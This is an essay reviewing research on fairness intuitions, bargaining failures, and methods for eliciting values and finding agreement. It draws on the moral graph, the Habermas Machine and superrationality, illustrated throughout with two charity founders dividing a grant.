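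*Resource Rational Contractualism* places virtual bargaining within a wider theory in which people use several shortcuts to find agreements that would benefit everyone. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, have begun to build a probabilistic model of virtual bargaining. If the theory is right, fairness intuitions stand in for negotiation and take less effort, and they should work best among a few people who know each other's circumstances. Levine and colleagues suspect that simple virtual bargaining is limited to small groups.

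### Impartial people who disagree

Even people with nothing to gain can disagree about what division is fair. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked young people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. In one version, the two men care only about a vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams of it from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. If Smith takes all the avocados and four grapefruit, and Jones takes the other eight grapefruit, each gets 800 milligrams. In another version, the men differ only in taste. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and hates avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either fruit.

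The researchers also made the fruit less useful to Smith, or made him like it less. Respondents chose from five divisions. The last column gives the chance, calculated from the published percentages, that two random respondents would choose the same division.

| What differs, and Smith's figure (Jones's is 100) | Respondents | Chose equal benefit | Gave Jones all the grapefruit | Chance that two agree |
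|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Needs, 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% | 68% |
| Needs, 9.1 | 52 | 38% | 12% | 26% |
| Tastes, 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% | 27% |
| Tastes, 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% | 32% |

When the men differed moderately in need, most people compensated Smith for his poor digestion. Once his need became extreme, most people no longer agreed on an answer, because equalising the vitamin would then leave Jones with only two grapefruit. People were much less willing to compensate Smith for lukewarm tastes. When the men differed in taste, the most popular answer was to give Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which produces the largest total, but fewer than half chose it.

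This is a good argument for intuition in one respect. The numbers in the first and fourth rows are identical, so any rule based only on utilities must divide the fruit the same way in both. The rules that add gains, multiply them or raise the smallest one all have this defect. Most respondents took into account whether the numbers described a need or a taste, which these rules leave out.

But somebody has to decide whether a claim is a need or a taste. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, which might count as a need, a taste or something else. Ruth may think sick families need clinics and Tom merely has a taste for legal advice, while Tom thinks a family facing eviction needs a lawyer. They could then share the intuition that needs come first and still disagree about the grant.

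These intuitions also proved hard to turn into a rule. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* used similar questions to examine a general formula, that people's rewards should be proportional to whatever makes them deserving. The formula was very hard to make more specific without inventing special rules for particular cases. This gives some support to the idea that a compromise guided by intuition will be vague, though each respondent gave an exact answer about the fruit.

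People disagree more when they have produced what they are dividing. In 2007 Alexander Cappelen and colleagues published an experiment in which participants chose how much to invest, received a high or low rate of return by luck, and then divided a pair's joint earnings. Suppose Ruth invests £100 and gets back £400, while Tom invests £200 and, through bad luck, gets back only £200. An equal division gives each £300. If each keeps what their own investment earned, Ruth gets £400 and Tom £200. Dividing the money in proportion to what they invested, which reflects their choices but not their luck, gives Ruth £200 and Tom £400. Participants' choices in the experiment reflected all three ideas of fairness, so sincere people could disagree about whether Ruth should get £200, £300 or £400.

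### Where people come from and which side they are on

Two people who grew up in the same place may at least share an ideal of fairness, but these ideals vary between countries. Ingvild Almås, Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden asked Americans and Norwegians to redistribute pay between two workers. People in both countries accepted more inequality when it came from performance than from luck, but Americans accepted more overall. Their later surveys with Erik Sørensen found large differences among many more countries.

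The ultimatum game gives similar evidence. In 2005, Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared experiments from 15 small-scale societies and found that offers varied much more than they do among university students. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon often made low offers, and responders nearly always accepted them. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people sometimes rejected offers of more than half. The researchers linked these rejections to local customs under which accepting a gift creates a debt, which can make a generous offer unwelcome. People in societies that relied more on markets tended to offer more, so the students' preference for an equal split probably depends partly on how they live.

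What people consider fair also depends on which side they are on. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed this in the 1990s with a legal dispute based on a real traffic accident. One participant represented an injured motorcyclist suing for damages, and the other represented the car driver. Both read the same case materials, estimated what a judge would award, and said what settlement they thought fair. They earned money for accurate estimates, so they had a reason to be honest, and their opponents did not see the estimates. The two then tried to settle and faced costs if they couldn't.

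Participants acting for the motorcyclist still gave higher estimates than those acting for the driver. Pairs whose estimates were further apart were less likely to settle. Some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the materials. Their estimates were less biased, and they settled more often. So the bias seems to arise largely while people are taking in the evidence. Someone who reads a case as the driver's representative may sincerely find the driver's arguments stronger.

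This is more worrying for Ruth and Tom than deliberate exaggeration, because neither would notice it. By the time the donor asks for a decision, Ruth has spent years reading about clinics and Tom has spent years with families who couldn't afford a lawyer. Each may read the same report and think it confirms what they already thought was fair. But the experiments involved strangers arguing over money, and two founders who like each other may try harder to see the other side.

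### Fair-minded people with no deal

Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, prove that whether people who care about fairness bargain more easily than selfish people depends on how compatible their ideas of a fair share are. In their model, people value their share of the money but dislike receiving a share they consider unfair. If the shares that the two sides consider fair for themselves add up to the whole sum, there is always a deal that both prefer to no deal. If they add up to more, there may be no such deal.

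Suppose Ruth and Tom can now divide the £200,000 and spend their shares separately. Ruth thinks she should control £140,000 because she found the donor, and Tom thinks he should control £140,000 because clinics received most of last year's money. A simple version of the model is:

value of a deal = own share − (weight × distance between own share and fair share)

Failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to each party. If both give fairness a weight of 0, they are selfish and would accept any positive amount. If the weight is 2, each will accept about £93,000 or more, so an equal split works. If it is 3, each needs at least £105,000. Together that is £210,000, which is more than there is to divide. They then fail to agree because they care too much about fairness, even though each would gain money from almost any deal.

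Greater concern for fairness is harmless if the founders agree on what is fair. If both think £100,000 each is right, they will accept fewer other divisions as the weight they put on fairness grows, but they will always accept the equal split. Birkeland and Tungodden note that the common advice to focus on fairness in negotiations may lead to failure if both sides insist on their own idea of fairness. They quote the political theorist Jon Elster, who thought that people with conflicting norms could still compromise if they "pour some water in their wine" and let self-interest count for more.

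Birkeland also ran an experiment in which people earned money by typing words. Luck decided whether each person was paid a high or low price per word. Pairs then made alternating offers about how to divide their joint earnings, which shrank by 4 per cent with each extra round. In all 15 cases where both people had typed the same amount at the same price, they divided the money equally. In the 97 cases where the amount or the price differed, 51 per cent of the divisions were unequal. Only one of the 15 negotiations lasted more than five rounds, compared with 22 of the 97. By the sixth round, a pair had lost nearly a fifth of the money. So differences in contribution made some negotiations slower and costlier, though people often still agreed on a division.

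Two people can fail even if neither claims a larger share than an impartial person would give them. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a game with two possible agreements. If we let Ruth and Tom play it, their gains are:

| Outcome | Ruth's gain | Tom's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose plan A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
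| Both choose plan B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| They toss a coin between A and B (average gains) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| They choose different plans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan A has the largest total gain, plan B gives the most to whoever gains least, and the coin toss has the largest product of average gains. Each of these is a respectable reason for choosing an option. If Ruth insists on the largest total and Tom on helping whoever gains least, they choose different plans and get nothing. In the virtual-bargaining game, one agreement gives the players gains of 10 and 9 and the other gives them 1 and 11. All three rules select the first, so the players can imagine the same negotiation. For Ruth and Tom, imagining a negotiation doesn't show which principle they would agree on.

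Stastny and colleagues trained software agents separately and then had them play together. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse with partners trained on the same standard, and much worse with partners trained on a different one. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, where the best result by either standard would score 1, two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82. The worst pairing, between an agent that maximised the total and one that tried to avoid inequality, scored 0.12. Some agents also punished partners for following a different standard, as if they were cheating. People may make the same mistake and accuse each other of bad faith when they only disagree about what is fair.

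The agents did better when they could recognise that a partner was following another reasonable standard and switch to it. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, replacing the inequality-averse partner with one that would accept either standard raised the score to 0.69. In the simple game, the agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable standard in common. But flexibility puts an agent at a disadvantage with a stubborn partner, because it ends up following whichever standard that partner insists on. For example, if Tom will consider both plans and Ruth will only discuss A, they will choose A.

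These agents had fixed standards and knew each other's gains in full, so we can infer little about human negotiations from their failure rates. But the failures show that parties can disagree even when their values are not vague. Ruth and Tom could fail to reach a deal even if better elicitation gave them every number in the table.

### When Ruth and Tom would need a rule

If the founders had contributed equally and wanted only to divide a sum of money, they probably wouldn't need a formal procedure. They come from the same place, can talk for as long as they like, and would both think of an equal split. Finding a better rule would take a while, and any gain might not be worth the time. The evidence for step 4 is strongest in cases like this, where the two sides' positions are symmetrical and there is one good that both can see and count.

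The donor's three plans are harder. Funding one clinic and one legal office looks like an equal split and might serve as a focal point. But if the clinic cost £130,000 and the office £70,000, equal numbers of projects and equal amounts of money would be different compromises, just as equal tickets and equal winnings were in Roth's experiments. If the clinic also helped four times as many people, the founders would have a third standard, the number of people helped. Their intuitions might settle the matter, but each founder would be tempted to focus on the kind of equality that suited their own project.

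Explicit rules could help Ruth and Tom find out what they disagree about. If they estimate each other's gains and compare the plans by the total gain and then by the smaller gain, they may find that both rules select the same plan, and they could stop arguing about principles. If the rules select different plans, Ruth will know that Tom is following another reasonable standard and isn't trying to cheat her.

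Ruth and Tom could end up disputing the rule itself, since a founder who can work out which plan each rule favours may prefer the rule that favours their own. The legal-dispute experiments suggest choosing the rule earlier. Before the donor names any projects, when neither founder knows whom the rule would favour, they could agree to use the smaller-gain rule and to toss a coin if two plans are too close to separate. They would still have to estimate their gains later, when their sympathies could influence the numbers, so they might ask someone with no stake in either project to check the estimates. In later work, Babcock and Loewenstein's team found that people settled more often if they first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Ruth could do this for the clinics, and Tom for the legal offices, before they compare estimates.

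## Trials of methods that draw out values and seek agreement

Ruth and Tom can't make much use of even the simplest compromise rule until they can say roughly what each plan is worth to them. Several teams have designed methods to help people work this out, and some have tested whether people then agree. A method could seem to succeed even if it gave people new values, or got them to endorse the same words while they still wanted different things done.

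### Building values with the people affected

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, criticise surveys in which economists price things nobody sells, such as a clean lake, by asking people what they would pay to protect them. Gregory and colleagues think people can care strongly about a lake without having any price in mind. In an experiment they cite, people compared a death from various causes with a loss of money and rated how serious the death was for society. The loss was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group rated a death from alcohol as 0.91 times as serious as the loss, and the second group rated it as 0.89 times as serious. The groups' ratings of 34 causes followed almost the same pattern, yet the prices they implied differed by a factor of 100.

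If people construct a price while answering, the researcher may as well help them do it carefully. Gregory and colleagues compare this role to an architect's rather than an archaeologist's. In their method, an analyst meets three to ten small groups with different views and asks what matters to them about, say, pollution in Lake Michigan. The analyst arranges the answers in a tree, with broad concerns such as scenic beauty at the top and measures such as dead fish per acre of beach at the bottom. All the groups should accept the tree as complete, which should help capture objectives that people forget when they make their own lists.

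Each group then scores the possible results on every measure from 0 to 100, and says how much the full range of one measure matters compared with the full range of another. The analyst adds up the weighted scores, tests which of them affect the total most, and checks the group's answers against each other. For example, if a group says that measure A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, the analyst asks whether A matters eight times as much as C.

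In this process, Ruth would have to say whether going from no clinics to two matters more to her than going from no legal offices to two, and by how much, rather than just that "health comes first."

The 1993 article proposes the method without testing it, but Gregory and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Peter Gardiner and Ward Edwards as encouraging evidence that such methods reduce disagreement. People with an interest in planning the Californian coast rated proposed developments both as a whole and one attribute at a time. Conservationists and supporters of development disagreed much less when they rated attributes separately. Part of this reduction could come from the way the ratings are added up. If two people agree about parking and building height but disagree completely about the view, their totals will be close as long as the view has a small weight, though they may still disagree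 about whether to allow the building.

A real decision is a better test. In the 1990s, Tim McDaniels, Gregory and Daryl Fields used a similar process with a committee advising on how a power company should release water from a dam on the Alouette River in British Columbia. The members set out their objectives, compared plans by their likely effects, and agreed on one that gave fish more water but produced less electricity. Anyone could check whether the company carried out the plan. But no similar committee worked on the same problem with a different method, so we can't tell how much this one contributed.

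Gregory and colleagues accept that their method produces values, at least in numerical form, so its success is hard to judge because there is no true figure to compare the result with. When groups reach different totals, Gregory and colleagues suggest that the analyst ask each group whether it could accept small changes to its weights that would bring the totals closer. Ruth might well accept a slightly lower weight for health because she never had an exact one in mind, in which case her vagueness would make a compromise easier. She might also accept it because a patient expert kept asking.

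### Maps without numbers

Some people find it repugnant to put numbers on what they care about. Peter Levine's maps use no numbers and instead link a person's moral ideas by "because". A map shows which ideas support many others and would therefore be hard to give up. Levine thinks people deliberate better if their ideas are connected by many routes. If everything a person believes depends on one idea, they have little to discuss with someone who rejects it.

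Ruth's map might connect clinics to keeping young families in the district, and Tom's might connect legal advice to the same aim, because evictions drive families away. Ruth and Tom could then judge the donor's plans by that shared aim, although neither thought to write it into the charity's purpose. But the maps wouldn't show how many legal offices are worth one clinic.

The links also record stated reasons, which may be rationalisations. Tom could test one of Ruth's reasons by asking her to suppose that young families would stay whatever the charity did. If she still wanted the clinic just as much, keeping families there probably wasn't her real reason. Levine's small pilot didn't test the maps in this way, or test whether they help people to agree.

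### The moral graph

The moral graph is also a network, but it connects the values of many people. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed it to find values for AI systems to follow. They tried it with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion she is considering, and said what a good reply should take into account.

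A chatbot based on the language model GPT-4 then interviewed them. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. It kept returning to what they paid attention to when they made such choices. From the answers, GPT-4 wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The list left out anything that was only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a good talk, but only the intimacy would go on the card.

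Participants next read three stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another. They said whether each person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one or balanced it with something else important. If most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values using PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value ranks high if people judge it wiser than other high-ranking values, so it doesn't need to be the most popular.

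The interview produced a card for 97 per cent of participants, and 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process. Another 89 per cent figure is harder to interpret because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the main text, it is the share who thought their value's position in the graph was fair, but in an appendix it is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The second would be a much stronger result, since people can think their value was placed fairly and still prefer it to the winner.

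One participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. In the interview, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but had changed her mind as her faith matured. The winning value in her part of the graph was about a person's own relationship with their faith and conscience. She and a supporter of abortion rights might both like a reply based on that value, but it doesn't settle what the girl should do, which was the subject of her first answer. The interview may have drawn out something that mattered more to her than the rule against abortion, or it may have moved her to a subject on which fewer people disagree.

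The participants' approval doesn't show which of these happened. The software sometimes replaced a person's card with an existing one that it classed as expressing the same value, and 95 per cent of participants later felt the resulting card represented them well. But the choice blindness experiments suggest that approving a well-written card is weak evidence of having held the value before. Researchers could test this by giving some people a stranger's card, or by checking whether a card predicts its owner's later choices.

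The stories are also a problem, because GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model's biases could affect the graph and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing people an equally good story about the opposite change would help test this. If people approved of both, the arrows would depend more on the storytelling than on the values.

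The values may also be too general to settle much. When participants chose values that would be wise to apply to their question, they picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for it and 38.3 per cent of those written for other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that many cards suit almost any question, in which case people could easily agree on them and still struggle to decide anything with them. No independent team seems to have repeated the trial.

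### The case for richer descriptions of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025) makes a wider case for "thick models of value", structured descriptions that restrict what counts as a value and can record how values support one another. All three creators of the moral graph worked on the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment of their method.

Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking of options mixes values with everything else that affects choices, including addiction and social pressure. A ranking also leaves out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the difference looks like one of taste, though each group may have arguments that the other could answer. Written principles can be too vague to settle particular cases. An AI system told to "be helpful" still has to work out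 whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

Edelman and colleagues also warn that, after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to separate what a person values from suggestions they merely accepted. The same worry applies to the moral graph, because GPT-4 writes the cards. A strict format can keep slogans off a card, but it doesn't show whether the content came from the person or from GPT-4.

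A richer description could still help Tom where a utility function for the donor's three plans could not. Suppose he learns that Ruth mainly attends to whether a sick child can see a nurse on the same day. He could suggest that a nurse work from a room in the legal office, a plan neither founder had considered. But he wouldn't know how much legal advice she would give up for the nurse, because the moral graph records which value is wiser in a situation but not by how much. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few working examples.

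### The Habermas Machine

It may be possible to skip describing each person's values and look directly for a text that everyone can endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator to do this and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

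Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the leading statements. The members then ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft new versions for a second vote.

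This is a formal compromise procedure that works from vague descriptions. Members supply ordinary paragraphs, and an exact voting rule selects another paragraph as the result, but that paragraph may be as vague as theirs.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. The other members preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they were not professionals. The system's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

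The researchers also asked people for their positions before and after deliberating. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits three to two scores 20 and a group that splits four to one scores 60.

| Participants | Preferred the revised statement to the first one | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First set of groups, with the machine | 68% | +8.6 points |
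| Second set of groups, with the machine | 64% | +9.3 points |
| Third set of groups, with the machine | 66% | +5.9 points |
| Groups that only read each other's opinions | not applicable | −0.5 points (could be chance) |

In a group of five, one person changing sides can move the score by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is roughly what we would see if one person joined the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Reading other people's opinions had no such effect, so the mediation seems to matter. The mediation may not need AI, because opinions converged to a similar degree when groups preferred the human mediator's statement.

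Participants reported no change in their view after 60 per cent of discussions, yet after two-thirds of discussions they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. The machine may have put into words what they had struggled to say, which would make it very useful to people who can't articulate their values. Or they may have adopted the statement as their own because it was fluent. They could criticise it, though, and in a further experiment groups preferred revisions that took account of their criticisms to revisions that ignored them.

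If the machine changes people's views, it could push many groups the same way. Tessler and colleagues looked for this in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. The groups tended to shift in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts. Views on Brexit didn't change, perhaps because people had already made up their minds.

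Other studies give more reason to worry about AI interviewers and mediators. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgments about sacrificing one person to save five, even when it came without an argument. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that talking to a chatbot about immoral acts changed how people judged those acts, and it included a follow-up about two weeks later. A system that only asks questions or drafts statements may have less influence than one that gives advice, but researchers would have to compare them to find out.

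### Agreement on a statement and agreement on a plan

None of the groups that used the Habermas Machine had to act on its statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that common ground can consist of things people accept for the sake of discussion without deeply believing them. The statements are proposals for further debate rather than binding policies, and may only set out what a group agrees and disagrees about. In very large groups, a system that seeks the widest endorsement might produce bland statements with little content.

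Tessler and colleagues also leave open whether people would take part in good faith if real political decisions depended on the result. The 2024 experiments suggest one way to exploit the system. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. The increase is good if the machine had overlooked sincere objections, but Tom might learn to exaggerate his to get a better deal.

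*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two critics who question the aim of seeking agreement. Volpe argues that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with free deliberation, and that Habermas didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choices about what to optimise and how to combine opinions assume a view of what deliberation is for. The choice between maximising the founders' total gain and protecting whoever gains least also assumes such a view.

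Members of the groups never spoke to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Those relationships matter more to Ruth and Tom than to strangers, because they have to run a charity together afterwards. *Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, since people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. Someone who can't articulate her values would depend on a representative that had to guess them.

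The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people may not need to agree on values to agree on what to do. Judges often agree about who should win a case while holding different theories of law. People can likewise agree to protect an endangered species whether they think that God made it, that it might yield a medicine, or that other species depend on it. He argued that such agreements save time and show respect, because nobody has to give up their deepest commitments and the losing side loses only one decision.

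Ruth and Tom could likewise agree to fund one clinic and one legal office without agreeing on why. If their stated reasons are rationalisations, leaving them out may even be better, since Ruth and Tom could otherwise spend weeks reconciling reasons that never influenced either of them.

Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and others in the United States took part in consultations on who should receive donated kidneys. The process took 20 years, but it produced a formula that weighs ten variables and can rank patients without recording why anyone supported the weights.

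Sunstein also describes the opposite case, where people share an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Many people support equality but disagree about affirmative action. Statements from the Habermas Machine and values from the moral graph could easily produce this kind of agreement. Ruth and Tom might both sign "we put the poorest families first" and still want different plans. To check, they could each write down separately which of the donor's plans the sentence supports.

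An agreement without reasons is less helpful when a new case comes up. Sunstein expects judges to reason by analogy from earlier decisions, and the founders could do the same. But suppose the donor returns with money for a school. Ruth may think they chose the mixed plan because it served the most people, and Tom may think they chose it because each of them got one project. They would then draw different conclusions from the earlier grant, and would have to discuss the reasons they had left out.

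## Compromise with collaborators who cannot be asked

Ruth can ask Tom what he wants, and he can complain if she gets it wrong. Oesterheld wrote about vague compromise with a harder case in mind, where the other side is too far away for any message to reach it.

### Cooperating without contact

The idea comes from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983 and Oesterheld adapted. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each replies C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting the others. Sending C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. Each player cares only about their own money. Each gets $38 if everyone sends C and $5 if everyone sends D. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D, so under standard game theory, each player should send D.

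The letter adds that Hofstadter picked the players because they think alike about such problems. Oesterheld argues that your choice is therefore evidence about theirs, and that you should send C. The evidence needn't be very strong. If sending C raises the chance that each other player sends C by more than about 13 percentage points, you can expect to gain more than the $5 you give up. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Many philosophers reject it because they think a choice should depend only on what it causes, and your choice doesn't affect what the other players send.

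When Hofstadter tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. Of the six who cooperated, one had tossed a coin and another didn't want to appear in print as a defector.

Oesterheld extends the game to a universe that is probably large enough to contain vast numbers of civilisations. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains where you live. You could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to you, or build a thriving society worth 100 to distant beings who value art and knowledge. One of those beings may live among wonderful art and widespread misery, and could easily relieve the misery. Neither of you can influence the other, but if you reason alike, your decision to help is evidence that she will help too. You needn't help the same beings who help you, as long as agents like you adopt the same policy.

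### Guessing what distant beings value

None of the elicitation methods works on someone who can't answer questions or be observed. Oesterheld claims only that we can get "at least weak evidence" about what such collaborators want.

Only some of these collaborators' values matter. If a species cares only about its own members, outsiders who will never meet one can do nothing for that species. We also don't need to know how distant beings want their friends to behave. Oesterheld looks for preferences about faraway events that would guide a being's actions, and starts with the preferences humans have.

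Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 if, for example, marijuana had become legal or many more people were atheists. People supported a change today if they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Their support depended much less on what they expected to happen to crime, poverty or technology. Oesterheld warns that the researchers didn't ask about overall welfare, which people may have been judging indirectly, and that a devout Jain and a Salafist Muslim would disagree about what moral behaviour is.

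Surveys of people likely to accept superrationality add little evidence about collaborators' values. Among professional philosophers, views on a puzzle that divides supporters and opponents of such reasoning correlated only weakly with their other views, at about 0.15 at most. Members of LessWrong, an online forum where many people accept the reasoning, are mostly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. But Oesterheld points out that early enthusiasts may differ from later adopters, just as computer users in 1970 differed from later ones.

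Evolution provides evidence besides surveys. Most intelligent beings have probably evolved or descend from beings that did, and evolution tends to produce some concern for those who can reciprocate. Cultural evolution may affect which beings discover superrationality. People with unusual values, for instance, have more to gain from cooperation and may take more interest in it. Oesterheld also expects care and fairness to be more widely shared than loyalty, authority and sanctity, because those three depend on whose country, leaders and rules are involved. But even people on Earth disagree about what is fair, as the experiments on dividing money showed.

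As with Ruth, we would also have to decide whether to serve the values distant beings have or those they would have if they knew more. We could easily take the second approach too far. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a mother reasons that everyone would put her son first if they had spent as much time with him as she has. Oesterheld would follow each being's own wishes about how to correct its values, but admits that finding out those wishes seems very difficult.

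Small errors might also ruin the result. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except a dislike of boredom, which therefore replays one excellent experience forever. Oesterheld thinks this is less of a problem here, because we don't have to match the values of any particular species. If the values of distant beings are spread fairly evenly over the possibilities, slightly missing one group's values will help another group, but if they form small clusters that are far apart, a near miss may help nobody.

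Post-hoc rationalisation only partly weakens the survey evidence, because Bain's team compared people's predictions with the policies they supported and didn't rely on their stated reasons. But a prediction can be a rationalisation too. Someone who already wants marijuana legalised may predict a kinder society to justify it, much as people who condemn the brother and sister may infer that the couple must come to harm. The wish to look good could also distort people's answers, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. Philosophers, for instance, are much more likely than other people to say that eating meat is wrong, but they eat nearly as much of it. The bigger problem is that even perfectly accurate answers would describe only humans.

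### Rules of thumb and what they require

Ruth and Tom could already use some of Oesterheld's informal rules. The table lists all seven and what a person would need to know to follow each one when the collaborators cannot be asked.

| Rule | What one needs to know |
|---|---|
| Let others' values have a resource that is very useful to them and only mildly useful to yours | Roughly how much each side would gain, and which values are common |
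| Give extra attention to values that one can rarely serve, when a chance comes up | How often such chances arise elsewhere |
| Spend nothing on a dispute in which the two sides are about equal | How many collaborators, or how many resources, each side has |
| Serve many values at once, and put concerns peculiar to a few lower down | Which concerns are widely shared |
| Try to increase the total benefit, not your own share | What counts as a benefit to the others |
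| Favour the common values that have most at stake in your decision | How the stakes compare between values |
| Ask whether collaborators with other values would plausibly decide the same way | How they reason, and something about what they want |

The first rule can work despite large errors. In the example of suffering and art, you could overestimate the benefit to the others tenfold, and the actual benefit would still be worth ten times what you gave up. The third rule is more sensitive to errors because it depends on how many supporters each side has. Charities for and against gun control could count each other's supporters and agree to spend some of their money on something else, but we have no way to count supporters in other galaxies.

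Some actions require even less knowledge of what distant collaborators value. Oesterheld suggests researching those values and making sure that future AI systems, which may understand them better than we do, cooperate with those collaborators. Oesterheld also argues that being surer of our own values gives us no special reason to favour them, because we don't know how common they are in the universe either.

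### An ideal procedure and a usable one

In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Lukas Gloor asks how people could apply Oesterheld's proposal, multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). An ideal reasoner would maximise Oesterheld's weighted sum, the one that gives everyone the same expected gain. To set the weights, the reasoner would have to work out what agents in every kind of situation could do for every set of values, and how often they would get it wrong. Gloor advises readers not to attempt this calculation.

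The practical version starts with values that people on Earth hold. You weight each by how many of its supporters take superrationality seriously and how much influence they have, then use surveys of moral intuitions to correct for accidents of history. Next, you ask supporters what would help them most, and look for ways to make each project better for the others. Values that lose out get extra weight. Finally, you do the work you are best placed to do compared with other interested people. Gloor also suggests deciding at random when to study unfamiliar values, so that rare ones get some attention.

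So we ask people as stand-ins for beings we can't ask, which brings back the problems with stated values. Gloor argues that if we help the values we know best, civilisations elsewhere will probably do the same with the values they know, not that the people we ask are the real partners in the compromise. Gloor calls the post half-baked and isn't sure the procedure would still produce gains once people's mistakes are taken into account.

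### Superrationalizing

Gloor worries most about people who think they follow an impartial rule but act on a different one. Gloor calls this "superrationalizing", a word Oesterheld had used for idealising other people's values until they support what one already wanted.

Gloor imagines Straightforwardists, who want things that most other collaborators also want, and Complicatedists, who want things that are hard to provide and that few others care about. The Straightforwardists decide not to think too hard and to support whatever benefits many values, and they expect others to do the same. But they accept this crude rule only because it favours them, and Complicatedists have no such reason to adopt it.

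The Complicatedists can make the same mistake in reverse. They may fear being overlooked, so they devote themselves to a value even rarer than their own and expect everyone else to be equally careful. Or they may work on popular projects and trust someone in a better position to notice what Complicatedists need. If they don't look for such opportunities themselves, they have little reason to think others will.

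In ordinary bargaining, you can get a larger share by holding a self-serving view of fairness if the other side gives way. That can't happen here, because distant agents don't respond to what you say or do. You can expect to benefit only if agents with other values reason as you really do. If your real rule is to do what suits people like you, agents who reason the same way will do what suits people like them.

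This makes rationalisation more damaging than it is between the founders. If Ruth wrongly explains why she wants a clinic, Tom can still help her by giving her one. But what you can infer about distant agents from your choice depends on what caused that choice. So people's inability to see the causes of their moral judgements, which Oesterheld's footnote mentions, is a more direct problem for superrational cooperation than for describing values.

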